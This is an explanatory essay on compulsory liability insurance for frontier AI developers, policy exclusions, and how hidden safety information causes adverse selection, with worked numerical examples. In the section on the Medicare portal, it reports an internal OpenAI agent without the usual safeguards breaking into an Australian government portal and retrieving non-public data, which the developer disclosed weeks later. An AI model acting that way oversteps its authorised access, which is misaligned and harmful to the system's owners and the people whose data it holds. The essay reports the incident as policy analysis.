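# Compulsory liability insurance for frontier AI and the problem of private safety information

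## Liability insurance and the cover AI developers have now

Compulsory liability insurance is cover that the law requires a person or firm to hold before doing something that can hurt others. In most countries, for example, drivers must have car insurance that pays the people they injure. Some writers on AI policy want governments to require similar cover from frontier developers, the companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

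Compulsory liability insurance is appealing largely because insurers can charge more for greater risk. A reckless driver pays more than a careful one, and so has a financial reason to be careful. Insurers could in principle do the same with AI developers if they could tell the reckless ones from the careful ones. This is difficult because developers run safety tests that they don't publish and see incidents that outsiders never hear about. Without this private safety information, an insurer has to guess, and much of the argument over compulsory cover is about whether prices based on such guesses can still reflect risk.

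### How a liability policy works

Liability insurance pays what the policyholder owes to people it has harmed. First-party insurance pays for the policyholder's own losses. AI companies have a use for both, as Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, explain for the case of AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks with little or no human oversight. An agent can damage its owner's own systems, data or reputation, which is a first-party loss. It can also harm a customer or a member of the public, who then sues. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup that sells AI insurance, so his forecasts about the market need some caution. His definitions are standard.)

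Imagine that a developer sells hospitals an agent that schedules operations. A fault makes the agent cancel urgent surgery, several patients come to harm, and a court orders the developer to pay them $12 million. The developer holds a liability policy with these terms:

- a premium, which is the price of the policy, of $300,000 a year;
- a deductible, which is the first part of a loss and stays with the developer, of $1 million;
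- a limit, which is the most the insurer will pay, of $10 million on top of the deductible;
- a few exclusions, which are clauses that take a kind of loss out of the cover altogether.

The developer pays the first $1 million, the insurer pays the next $10 million, and the developer pays the last $1 million because it exceeds the policy's limit. The money goes to the patients, although they did not buy the policy. The policy does not cover the developer's refunds and lost sales, which are first-party losses. If the policy excluded injuries arising from AI, the insurer would pay nothing and the developer would owe the whole $12 million.

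If a claim of this size has a 2% chance of happening in a year, the insurer expects to pay 2% of $10 million, or $200,000. The other $100,000 of the premium goes to its expenses, its profit and a reserve for bad years. The premium therefore depends heavily on the 2% estimate. A car insurer can base its estimate on the records of millions of drivers, but nobody has such records for an AI model released last month, and the people with the best idea of the true figure probably work for the developer.

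Most companies hold several liability policies, and an AI accident may be covered by any of them or by none. The basic policy, commercial general liability, covers bodily injury, property damage, and a group of wrongs that insurers call "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation and some invasions of privacy. Cyber insurance covers data breaches. Technology errors and omissions insurance covers liability from software errors or failures, according to the law firm Fenwick. Directors and officers insurance covers claims made against executives personally.

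### Adverse selection, moral hazard, judgment-proofness and subrogation

Adverse selection is the tendency of riskier buyers to take more cover at a given price when the insurer cannot tell buyers apart. Suppose that half of all developers have a 1% chance of the $12 million accident and the other half have a 3% chance. An insurer that knows only the average will charge everyone a pooled premium of $300,000, so the careful developers pay too much for their risk and the dangerous ones pay too little. If the careful developers leave, the insurer has to raise the price, and in the worst case the market unravels.

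Moral hazard means that people have less incentive to prevent a loss when someone else will pay for it. Suppose a safety test costs $150,000 and would cut the chance of the accident from 2% to 0.5%. Without insurance, the test saves the developer an average of 1.5% of $12 million, or $180,000, so it is worth running. With the policy above, the developer bears only $2 million of the loss, so the test saves it $30,000 and it has no financial reason to run it. The insurer can restore the incentive by cutting the premium by $150,000, the amount the test saves the insurer, for developers that run the test. It can only do so if it knows who ran the test and whether it worked. Supporters of compulsory cover hope for informative premiums, which differ between developers according to their true risks and change as those risks change.

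A company is judgment-proof when it cannot pay the full damages a court could order against it. If the developer in the example had only $2 million and no insurance, it could lose at most $2 million, and the test would again be worth only $30,000 to it. Judgment-proof firms take too little care because they would not have to pay for all the harm they might cause.

Subrogation is the right of an insurer that has paid a loss to take over its policyholder's claim against whoever caused the loss. If the patients sue the hospital and the hospital's insurer pays them, that insurer can then use the hospital's claim to try to recover the money from the developer whose agent failed.

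### Why insurance needs liability behind it

Liability insurance protects a firm against legal claims, so a firm that expects no claims has no reason to buy it. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, made this point to a group advising California on frontier AI. The group's draft had suggested that incentives to insure might by themselves push companies to bear the costs they impose on the public. Weil and Arnold replied that the benefits of insurance depend on the prospect of liability. They wanted the text to name clear liability rules first, especially for harm to people who do not use the product, and then add incentives to insure.

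Making insurance compulsory does not solve this problem. A law can force every developer to buy a policy, but the insurer will still set the premium by the claims it expects to pay. If gaps in the law let only one in five groups injured by the scheduling agent recover anything, the chance of a payout drops from 2% to 0.4% and the expected payout from $200,000 to $40,000, though the agent is just as dangerous as before. Weil and Arnold list several ways this could happen: gaps in existing law, new safe harbours (rules that shield a company from suits if it follows certain practices), federal law that overrides state law, or courts and victims that do not enforce the rules. In each case, the premium would no longer reflect the risk of harm, however much the insurer knows.

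Weil and Arnold also distinguish between victims who are business customers and those who are bystanders. A business that buys a model can bargain with the developer over who pays if the model fails, so they would let contracts shift liability among developers, users and the firms between them. A bystander has no contract with any of them and cannot bargain. They think the case for liability is strongest there, and a duty to insure would matter most there too, because a bystander also cannot check beforehand that the developer could pay.

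AI developers already face enough liability to expect claims, though courts have settled few of the legal questions. OpenAI faces a wrongful-death suit from the parents of a 16-year-old who had talked with ChatGPT about ways of taking his own life before he did so. The New York Times and several authors are also suing OpenAI over copyright. Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement. Wolf River Electric sued Google for at least $110 million over false statements that it says appeared in an AI-generated search overview, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. Deployers, the businesses that build a developer's model or other AI into their own product or work, also get sued. A court ordered Air Canada to honour a discount that its customer service chatbot had invented.

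The insurance broker Gallagher counted nearly eleven times as many AI-related lawsuits in 2025 as in 2021, a rise of 978%, according to Insurance Journal (2026). The 2021 base must have been small. Patent and copyright disputes made up about 23% of the cases, and claims over privacy, misuse of personal data and similar issues made up another 10%. Most people who propose compulsory cover for frontier AI worry about other harms, such as a physical disaster or a large cyberattack, so the rising count is weak evidence about how courts will treat those.

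AI companies may also be more exposed to liability than earlier internet companies were. Section 230, a provision of a 1996 US law, largely shielded web portals and social media companies from liability for what users posted. Moody's Analytics argues that it may protect AI companies less because they materially contribute to the content, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report from the autumn of 2026 reprinted by Hindustan Times. If that is right, the first condition for a working insurance market is at least partly in place.

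### What frontier developers can buy

Brokers told the Journal that the large AI companies hold ordinary corporate policies, including general liability and cyber insurance. Industry insiders said AI claims could exceed the limits on those policies. Cover written specifically for AI exists, but only in small amounts.

The best-known figure is for OpenAI, which had secured cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks with Aon's help, according to an October 2025 Financial Times report citing people familiar with the policy. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Eye Using Investor Funds to Settle AI Copyright Lawsuits* (2025) includes the original report's important qualification that another person disputed the figure and put the true amount significantly lower. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* gives about $300 million without mentioning the dispute. Semafor's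 *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) mentions the dispute but calls Aon the insurer, when Aon is a broker, a firm that arranges cover between buyers and insurers. The $300 million is therefore best read as an upper limit, from anonymous sources, on the cover OpenAI held in 2025. The sources who disagreed about the amount agreed that it fell far short of the possible losses from the lawsuits OpenAI was facing.

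According to the same reporting, OpenAI considered insuring itself by setting aside some of the roughly $60 billion it had raised from investors. One source said the company had also discussed a captive, an insurer owned by the firm it insures, according to Briefly's *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*, which excerpts the Financial Times text. Anthropic was already using its own resources to pay part of its $1.5 billion settlement, which is five times the highest figure reported for OpenAI's AI cover.

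Self-insurance can be a sensible choice for a rich company, but it means that no outsider prices the company's risk. A captive insurer may have full access to its owner's test results, and so avoid the usual problem of knowing less than the company it insures. But the owner is in effect paying the premium to itself, so outsiders learn nothing about the risk from it.

Among outside sellers, the reinsurer Munich Re, which mainly insures other insurers, offers a policy for errors by AI models with limits of up to $50 million, a spokesman told the Journal. Two younger sellers, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) and the UK firm Testudo, have ties to Lloyd's of London, a marketplace where many separate groups of investors take on risks. AIUC's co-founder Rune Kvist used to work at Anthropic. Testudo's chief executive, George Lewin-Smith, said that the biggest AI companies would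 buy billions of dollars of cover and could afford it, but that no cover on that scale exists.

Lewin-Smith sells AI insurance, so it suits him to describe a large unmet demand. The same goes for Kvist, who spoke of gaps in the safety net, and for Nick Studer, head of the broker Marsh's insurance business, who said there was too little capacity for every aspect of the risk. The estimate that the largest AI companies are running up potential liabilities of tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars also comes from insurers that specialise in AI. The shortage is still believable because of how buyers have behaved. OpenAI would probably not have discussed a captive if it could have bought the cover it wanted at a tolerable price.

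The limits also reduce how much anyone can learn from a premium. Under a policy with a $50 million limit, the insurer pays the same amount for an accident that causes $60 million in damage as for one that causes $60 billion. It therefore has little reason, when it sets the price, to find out whether a developer's model could cause the larger accident. Even a very well informed insurer would be pricing the chance of a moderately bad event, so its premium would reveal almost nothing about the risk of catastrophe.

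A small policy can still be a useful signal. Insurers often test an AI system in simulation before they agree to cover it. The Hindustan Times reprint describes this process as a de facto audit, and developers can show the result to nervous investors and regulators. The signal's value depends on the tests and on what the developer lets the insurer see.

Trout and colleagues expect the market to grow a great deal, and claim that AI cover with limits in the billions is achievable by 2030 if insurers cooperate on shared incident data, standards and testing. Several insurers would provide this cover as a tower, each taking a layer of the loss above the one below. Trout has a personal interest in this forecast. The towers would be for enterprises that use AI agents, not for frontier developers, and the same blueprint advises insurers to exclude, for now, losses arising from failures of the upstream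 companies that supply the models. Three such suppliers account for over 80% of deployments, so one defect could produce claims from many customers at once. Kevin Kalinich of Aon said the industry could absorb a single $400 million loss, but not 1,000 or 10,000 correlated claims from one AI provider's error. For the very largest risks, the blueprint suggests arrangements beyond ordinary insurance, such as government backstops and a mutual owned jointly by the frontier developers.

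### Anthropic's share offering and its own resources

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, and US law required it to describe the investment's risks in a registration statement, the Form S-1. In its summary of those risks, Anthropic says that "our contractual protections and insurance may be insufficient" (quoted in International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*). The National Law Review quotes longer passages, in which Anthropic calls the market for AI-specific insurance "nascent and evolving" and says it may be unable to get cover for some AI liabilities on commercially reasonable terms, or at all. Anthropic adds that a catastrophic AI incident could cause more harm than any single insurer, or possibly even the whole industry, has the capacity or expertise to cover.

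Anthropic counts misuse by third parties, its models' own behaviour, and use in high-risk settings among its possible sources of liability. It also warns that war, terrorism or a natural disaster could interrupt its business for longer than its first-party insurance would cover.

A single warning of this kind is limited evidence. Companies that are about to go public commonly disclose a wide range of risks, as the finance professor Jay Ritter told CBS News in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, and lawyers have good reason to list everything, since investors may sue later over whatever the company left out. But the passage about insurance is more specific than it needed to be. Nearly any company could say that its policies might not cover every loss, whereas Anthropic mentions a shortage of expertise as well as capacity. More capital would fix the shortage of capacity, but it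 would not give insurers the expertise to judge a frontier model.

Anthropic hardly needs an insurer for smaller claims. It held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments on September 30, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The offering then raised $81.3 billion, or $107.3 billion including a private sale of shares to other technology companies. Munich Re's largest limit is about 0.04% of the September figure, and the $1.5 billion settlement is about 1%. A company with this much money has plenty to lose from an ordinary lawsuit, so it is not judgment-proof in any normal sense.

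At some loss between $1.5 billion and the hundreds of billions, even one of the richest developers becomes unable to pay. Anthropic has committed itself to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all of it for computing, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months. Trout and colleagues discuss a catastrophe with roughly $100 billion in direct damages. Paying for that would take about three quarters of Anthropic's September cash, much of which it needs for its suppliers, and an accident that bad would presumably hit its revenue and share price as well. A smaller developer would become unable to pay at a much smaller loss. Nobody can say exactly how large a loss Anthropic could pay for, but the policies on sale today cover far less than that.

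### Exclusions for generative AI

A few insurers have begun to sell AI cover, but many others have been preparing to exclude AI from their existing policies. Until recently, most business policies did not mention AI. If an AI tool caused a type of loss that the policy covered, the insurer would probably have to pay, although it had never charged for the risk. Insurers call this "silent" cover. Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risk is silent. Aon is a broker and earns money by helping clients with such problems, but Trout and colleagues also think that most of insurers' AI exposure is silent. They cite two survey findings as a sign that insurers have misjudged this exposure. Nearly half of the Lloyd's underwriters in one survey believed that their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, but only one in five businesses in another survey said that they had a mature system for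 governing autonomous agents.

The standard exclusions come from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a subsidiary of the data company Verisk that writes standard policy wording for much of the US market. ISO published its generative-AI forms in July 2025, with an effective date of January 2026. Three of them have received most of the attention.

| Form | Part of the cover it changes | Claims it removes if they arise out of generative AI |
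|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | General liability, Coverage B only | Personal and advertising injury |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations | Bodily injury and property damage |

CG 40 47 is the broadest exclusion. A policyholder with CG 40 48 loses cover for a chatbot's defamatory statement but keeps it for a physical injury. CG 35 08 applies to separate cover for harm from sold products and completed work, so it matters to companies that sell machines containing generative AI.

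According to the National Law Review's guide to the new exclusions, the words "arising out of" in these forms are often broader than business people expect, because the insurer can refuse a claim even if AI was only one cause of the loss. Rosanes, in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, gives the example of a builder who uses AI for a single cost estimate on an otherwise ordinary job. If that estimate contributes to a later accident, the exclusion could apply to the claim.

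Some insurers have written wider exclusions of their own. W. R. Berkley has what it calls an absolute exclusion for directors and officers, errors and omissions, and fiduciary policies. It applies to the use or development of AI in general, and to a policyholder's failure to detect AI content from someone else. Policyholder Pulse quotes a Hamilton exclusion for claims "in any way involving" generative AI. Verisk is considering further optional exclusions, including one for AI agents.

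Counts of regulatory filings can overstate how widely insurers exclude generative AI from their policies. Many insurers must file a new policy form with a US state before using it there. Once the form takes effect, the insurer may attach it to policies in that state but does not have to. The insurance marketplace Trades Coverage found 4,078 state-level records of generative-AI exclusions in these filings up to July 31, 2026, across 49 states and the District of Columbia. Of these, 2,369 were in force, as Rosanes reports. One insurer that files the same form in thirty states may produce thirty records without adding the exclusion to any contract.

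Some reports have already muddled the counts. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* gives 2,369 as the number of exclusions insurers had filed for general liability policies. In the more detailed account, that is the number in force, and the records also cover umbrella, small business, and errors and omissions policies. Trades Coverage sells insurance to contractors and so gains from their concern about gaps, but others can check a count of public filings.

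It is not known how many policies carry an exclusion. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the ISO forms, told Insurance Journal that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. AIG and Chubb can use the forms, but an AIG spokesman said the company adopts ISO's standard forms automatically, so having the option is little evidence that it plans to use them. The Bloomberg Law article, written by a law firm, describes a "limited rollout" so far and advises policyholders to worry more about older exclusions, such as those for professional services or data losses, which an insurer could use to deny an AI claim. The filings also mostly omit insurers outside the state filing system, which often cover large and unusual risks and may be the more important part of the market for a frontier developer.

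Most of the people who comment on the future of AI exclusions have a stake in it. Lam, whose company supplies the exclusions, makes the fair point that without them underwriters might walk away from a risky customer entirely. Studer of Marsh, which acts for insurance buyers, wrote to leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step", and said that Marsh would advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer imposed an exclusion. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, expects insurers to adopt exclusions rapidly in most kinds of cover, but she also thinks competition may lead some to cover the risk and charge for it.

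If the broad exclusions spread, they would affect victims of physical harm most. Cyber policies usually exclude bodily injury and physical damage, according to Digi24's *Avertismentul Anthropic*, a Romanian account of a CNBC report. General liability policies usually cover such claims, but CG 40 47 excludes them. A person injured by an AI system could then have a claim against a company whose cyber and general liability policies both exclude it.

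David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a White House AI task force, suggested that directors and officers insurance could help enforce the industry's voluntary agreement on internal controls. If staff reported a safety issue internally under the agreement, he wrote, an insurer could in some circumstances use that report to deny the executives cover. This might push executives to fix problems quickly, but it might equally teach them to keep problems out of writing, which would leave the insurer with even less information.

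AI-specific policies could fill the gaps left by exclusions, but their wording often fits frontier models badly. The Bloomberg Law article describes some that cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose, yet a frontier developer may replace its leading model several times within a one-year policy. It describes others that exclude "black-box" systems that the policyholder cannot explain. That exclusion could apply to frontier models, since Anthropic told its future shareholders that developers "cannot fully control any given output or behavior" of their models.

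## How hidden safety information changes an insurance market

A frontier developer's private safety information includes how its models did on tests for dangerous abilities, how often its staff got around the safeguards before release, which internal systems run without the safeguards customers get, and any near misses. An insurer would want all of this before quoting a price, especially the near misses, because they are some of the best evidence about the next year's claims.

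### The Medicare portal

One case from 2026 has an unusually full public timeline because an Australian senator requested the government's correspondence about it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one government institute, it broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

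OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review covering "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. According to the email, the model had read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to reporters about the delay on 23 September, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and said it should have handled its response better.

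So OpenAI knew about the breach for at least 29 days before it told the agency, and for about six weeks before Albanese spoke to reporters. An underwriter (the person at an insurer who decides what to cover and at what price) who quoted for OpenAI's liability in late August could not have found the incident in any public source. OpenAI may have told its own insurers promptly, but nothing public shows what it told them, and they would have depended on OpenAI for the information. Reporting rules don't always ensure prompt disclosure. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* that the EU code OpenAI had signed sets reporting deadlines, but not for the kind of incident she was covering, which involved a German wiki.

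The situation was different before August. OpenAI had recorded the breach by the 54th day after it happened, but for much of that time it probably didn't know about the breach either. The evidence was in its logs, but nobody had read it. Economists distinguish between facts that only the insurance buyer knows and facts that neither side knows, because a buyer can't exploit a fact it doesn't know. Most of the theory concerns the first kind.

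### How a voluntary market unravels

Suppose three developers could each have one kind of accident, which would cost the developer $1 billion. The chance of the accident in a given year is 1% for the safest developer, 3% for the middle one and 8% for the riskiest, so their expected yearly losses are $10 million, $30 million and $80 million. Each developer knows its own expected loss and will pay up to 1.25 times that amount to be rid of the risk, so their maximum prices are $12.5 million, $37.5 million and $100 million. For simplicity, assume insurers have no expenses and need no profit.

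An insurer that could tell the three developers apart would charge them $10 million, $30 million and $80 million, and all three would buy. An insurer that knows only the average has to charge each of them $40 million. The safest developer refuses, because that is more than three times its maximum. Its exit would raise the pooled premium to $55 million, but the middle developer already refuses at $40 million because its maximum is $37.5 million. Only the riskiest developer is left, and it pays $80 million.

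Lowering the price to $37.5 million would keep the middle developer in the market, but the insurer would collect $75 million from two buyers and expect to pay out $110 million, an expected loss of $35 million.

Akerlof (1970) described this process in *The Market for "Lemons"*, mainly with used cars, whose sellers know about faults that buyers can't see. He also applied it to medical insurance for people over 65. As the price rises, the people who still want to buy are increasingly those who expect to be ill, so the price has to rise again. In the example, the safest and middle developers miss out on gains of $2.5 million and $7.5 million a year because nobody can sell them policies priced at their own risk.

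The result depends on how much more than its expected loss a developer will pay. The middle developer would stay insured at a premium of $55 million if it were willing to pay about 1.8 times its expected loss, and the safest would stay at $40 million only if it would pay four times. Real developers may well be willing to pay less than 1.25 times. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*, observes that firms are typically risk-neutral, meaning they care about the average outcome and won't pay extra for certainty. Many large firms buy insurance anyway, he notes, partly for services such as claims handling and loss prevention. A company with more than $100 billion in cash has little reason to pay a quarter extra to avoid a $1 billion bill, and a judgment-proof company would value the cover even less, because part of any large loss would fall on its victims. A voluntary market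 for frontier AI could therefore lose its safer buyers more easily than the example suggests.

### Compulsory cover at one price

If the law makes all three developers buy the same policy for $40 million each, the insurer collects $120 million, which equals its expected payout. Nobody can leave, so the price doesn't climb. Akerlof used the same reasoning to defend Medicare, the American programme that insures older people. He argued that everyone in a group might be willing to pay the expected cost of their own cover, yet no private insurer could afford to sell it to them, so a compulsory scheme could be worth its cost.

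The gain comes with a large transfer from safer developers to riskier ones. The safest developer pays $27.5 million more than the policy is worth to it, and the riskiest pays $40 million less than it would pay alone. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern among simulated customers of AI agents. When an insurer charged one price per product, customers with little at stake overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 for each monitored task, while some financial firms received a hidden subsidy of up to $55,000. The losses were generated by rules written for the simulation, so the amounts are a poor guide to real claims. But any single price will produce a transfer in the same direction when customers' risks differ.

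Compulsion keeps the safer developers in the market, but the insurer knows no more than it did before the law passed, so a regulator or an investor can't tell from the $40 million premium which developer is dangerous. The developers also have less reason to improve. If the riskiest developer spends $10 million a year on safeguards that cut its expected loss from $80 million to $50 million, the average expected loss falls from $40 million to $30 million. Once the insurer notices and lowers the premium to match, the developer only recovers the $10 million it spent, while its two rivals each save $10 million without spending anything. If the insurer doesn't notice, the developer recovers nothing.

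### Letting developers choose their limits and deductibles

Insurers may be able to tell safe buyers from risky ones without seeing their files. Rothschild and Stiglitz (1976), in *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets*, showed how a buyer's choice of policy can reveal its risk. A safe buyer minds a low limit or a large deductible less than a risky buyer does, because it expects fewer accidents. An insurer can therefore offer both cheap policies with little cover and expensive policies with a lot, so that safe buyers choose the former and risky buyers the latter.

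Rothschild and Stiglitz modeled two kinds of risk-averse buyer. The arithmetic is easier with the three developers if each values any policy at 1.25 times the payout it expects from it. Insurers could then offer the following menu.

| Developer | Chance of the accident | Limit it chooses | Premium | Premium per $100 of cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safest | 1% | $75 million | $0.75 million | $1 |
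| Middle | 3% | $280 million | $8.4 million | $3 |
| Riskiest | 8% | $1 billion | $80 million | $8 |

The riskiest developer could buy the middle policy at its lower rate, which would be worth $28 million to it and cost $8.4 million, a gain of $19.6 million. Full cover is worth $100 million to it and costs $80 million, a gain of $20 million, so it buys full cover. If the insurer raised the middle limit to $300 million, the riskiest developer's gain from that policy would rise to $21 million. It would then switch, and the insurer would lose money. For the same reason, the insurer can offer the safest developer a limit of only about $75 million.

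Anyone who saw these premium rates could work out each developer's risk, even though no outsider had read the test results. But the safest developer has cover for only 7.5% of its possible loss. If it can't pay the other $925 million itself, its victims won't be fully compensated. A deductible can also reveal which buyers are safe, but it has the same drawback as a limit, because a safe buyer proves that it is safe by keeping most of the risk.

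The menu also fails when risky buyers are rare. If the market has no developers of the safest kind, and nineteen middle developers for every one of the riskiest kind, the average expected loss is $32.5 million. A new insurer could sell everyone full cover at that price. Each middle developer would gain $5 million from that cover, compared with $2.1 million from the menu, so they would all switch.

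The pooled policy doesn't last either. A rival could offer a limit of $900 million for $28 million, which the middle developers would slightly prefer to full cover at $32.5 million. The riskiest developers would rather keep full cover at that price. The first insurer would then have only the riskiest customers, whose premiums would cover less than half of what they cost it, and would have to withdraw. In a case like this there is no equilibrium in Rothschild and Stiglitz's sense, meaning a set of policies that don't lose money and that no rival can profitably undercut. With these numbers, the menu survives only if at least about one developer in nine is in the riskiest group. One such company among six would be enough, but the threshold changes with the gap between the risks and with how much extra developers will pay for cover.

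Economists have proposed several accounts of what insurers would do when no such equilibrium exists. *Characterization and Uniqueness of Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance* (Farinha Luz, 2014) models insurers as players in a game. Its result matches Rothschild and Stiglitz's whenever their equilibrium exists. When it does not, insurers choose at random among pairs of policies in which one group of buyers subsidises the other. Premiums in such a market would reflect the subsidy and the insurers' random choices as well as the buyer's risk.

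Azevedo and Gottlieb (2017) also criticize the older model for assuming that buyers differ only in their risk, despite evidence that real buyers have several kinds of private information. This assumption is a serious problem when the model is applied to frontier AI. Anthropic has enough cash to accept an enormous deductible whether or not its models are safe. A start-up with equally safe models might need nearly full cover before any large customer would sign a contract. An insurer that took a large deductible as a sign of safety would often be measuring how much cash a company has.

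### Cover from several insurers

Rothschild and Stiglitz assumed that an insurer can see all the cover a buyer holds. If insurers could not see this, the riskiest developer in the example could buy three of the $280 million policies from different insurers and a $160 million policy from a fourth, all at the middle rate. It would then have full cover for $30 million instead of $80 million. Each insurer would believe it had sold one policy to a middle developer, and together they would lose $50 million in an average year.

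Stiglitz, Yun and Kosenko (2018), in *Characterization, Existence, and Pareto Optimality in Insurance Markets with Asymmetric Information*, studied a market in which insurers and buyers decide what to disclose about the policies they have sold or bought. They found that an equilibrium always exists. With two kinds of buyer, everyone buys some cover at a pooled price, even without compulsion. The risky buyers then buy enough extra cover at their own higher rate to be fully insured, and they don't disclose this second policy, which would identify them as risky. Arnott and Stiglitz, in *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets with Moral Hazard*, studied the related problem that people with more cover take less care. They found that insurers therefore try to restrict how much cover their clients buy in total, even when they can't observe that total.

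The largest corporate buyers use many insurers, but they can't easily hide this. An insurer that covers the layer from $200 million to $300 million in a tower knows that there are other layers below it, and the broker has the full list. Overlaps outside the tower are harder to see. A cyber policy and a professional liability policy might both pay for parts of the same accident. The developer's captive insurer might also buy reinsurance for a deductible that the outside insurer meant the developer to bear.

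### A compulsory minimum with voluntary top-ups

Few laws force everyone to hold an identical policy. Car insurance usually has a compulsory minimum, and drivers can buy more. A law for frontier AI could work the same way.

Suppose each of the three developers must hold $500 million of cover at the pooled rate of $4 per $100, which comes to $20 million each. Insurers then sell top-ups from a menu like the earlier one, but half the size. The riskiest developer buys another $500 million of cover for $40 million, the middle one about $140 million for $4.2 million, and the safest about $37.5 million for just under $0.4 million. Outsiders can learn about the developers' risk only from these top-ups. If the government raises the minimum to the full $1 billion to protect victims, developers no longer buy top-ups and outsiders lose that information. If it lowers the minimum, outsiders learn more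 from developers' choices, but victims have less protection. The government can avoid this trade-off only if insurers have another way to find out how risky each developer is, so that they can vary the price of the compulsory cover too.

*Adverse Selection and Pareto Improvements Through Compulsory Insurance* (Dahlby, 1981) showed that a compulsory minimum can leave both safe and risky buyers better off, even though the safe buyers subsidise the risky ones. The subsidy gives risky buyers less reason to imitate safe ones, so insurers can sell the safe buyers more cover. Safe buyers benefit only if they gain more from the extra cover than they lose through the subsidy, so a compulsory minimum works best when risky buyers are few. The middle developer here loses overall, because its compulsory policy costs $1.25 million more than it is worth to the developer and the top-up gains it only about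 $1 million.

Azevedo and Gottlieb found that a mandate, though meant to increase cover, can cause some buyers to hold less of it. The mandate brings safe buyers into the cheapest permitted policy, which lowers its price. Some buyers who would have chosen more cover then switch to it. Those who keep the generous policies are riskier on average, so the price of generous cover rises.

Much of the research on mandates concerns health insurance, where each person chooses one complete plan. *Supply, Demand and Selection in Insurance Markets* shows that conclusions about a market with two levels of cover depend on whether buyers choose between complete policies or buy cover in layers. Large companies usually buy liability cover in layers, so lawmakers should be careful about applying results from health insurance to AI liability insurance.

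### Insurance and costly promises

A safe company can also try to prove that it is safe, for example by promising to pay large damages if its product fails. Such a promise is cheap for a company whose product rarely fails and expensive for one whose product often does. Economists call this a costly signal. *Insuring the Fallback* (Bauer, 2026) models what happens to such promises when an insurer backs them. Bauer works at a compliance firm, and the paper builds on four of his other papers.

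Bauer considers professional services such as radiology and translation, where AI does the work and clients want to know whether anyone at the firm still has the skill to catch its mistakes. In an illustrative scenario, the AI fails in a quarter of jobs, skilled firms catch about 84% of the failures and unskilled firms catch about 17%. Clients can prove 60% of the failures that nobody catches. A promise to pay $1 million for a proven failure is believable because it costs a skilled firm about $24,000 a job in expected damages and an unskilled firm about $124,000.

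If an insurer covers the whole promise without monitoring the firms, both firms pay the same premium. The gap between them disappears, and clients can no longer use the promise to tell the firms apart. If the firm keeps a tenth of each loss, the gap shrinks to a tenth of its size, but the insurer's money lets the firm make a promise up to ten times as large, which brings the gap back to $100,000. In Bauer's model these effects cancel exactly. So unmonitored insurance destroys the signal only when the firm keeps none of the loss. When the firm keeps some, the insurer's money does not widen the range of jobs over which one promise can separate skilled firms from unskilled ones.

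The width of that range is proportional to

*W* + (1 + *λ*)*qK*

where *W* is the firm's own capital, *K* is the insurer's, *λ* is the insurer's markup, and *q* is the chance that the insurer's audit finds out how skilled the firm is. When the insurer never audits, *q* is zero and *K* drops out. With Bauer's numbers, the sum is 1.20 without audits and 3.45 with perfect ones.

Bauer also found that the insurer would not choose to audit firms if it had to pay for the audits. Charging every firm in the profession by the same reference earns the insurer extra from the skilled ones, and an audit would end that. The firm and the insurer together would gain from some auditing, and clients would gain more. If the results leak, however, the promise is less useful to clients because they already know what the audit found.

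Frontier developers differ greatly from the firms in Bauer's model. Those firms do many separate jobs whose failures are independent, whereas a frontier developer has one or a few main AI models, and a flaw can affect all their users at once. Clients in Bauer's model see a firm's promise before choosing the firm, but bystanders don't choose a developer, so a promise can't influence them. Bauer's firms also make their promises voluntarily, while the law imposes liability to bystanders. Even Bauer's model has an equilibrium in which no firm makes promises, and Bauer chose its numbers without estimating them from data.

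The formula does help compare rich developers with small ones. For a company as rich as Anthropic, *K* is tiny next to *W*, so insurance on the scale now sold would add almost nothing to a signal, even with perfect audits. The company's own potential losses would matter far more. The audit would matter a great deal for a small developer whose insurer could pay more than the developer could.

### Tests for adverse selection in other markets

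The theory predicts that, among buyers who look the same to the insurer, those who choose more cover will have more claims. Chiappori and Salanié (2000), in *Testing for Asymmetric Information in Insurance Markets*, tested this on inexperienced French drivers, who all had to hold liability insurance and could add comprehensive cover for their own cars. After allowing for what the insurer knew about each driver, they found no link between buying the extra cover and having more accidents.

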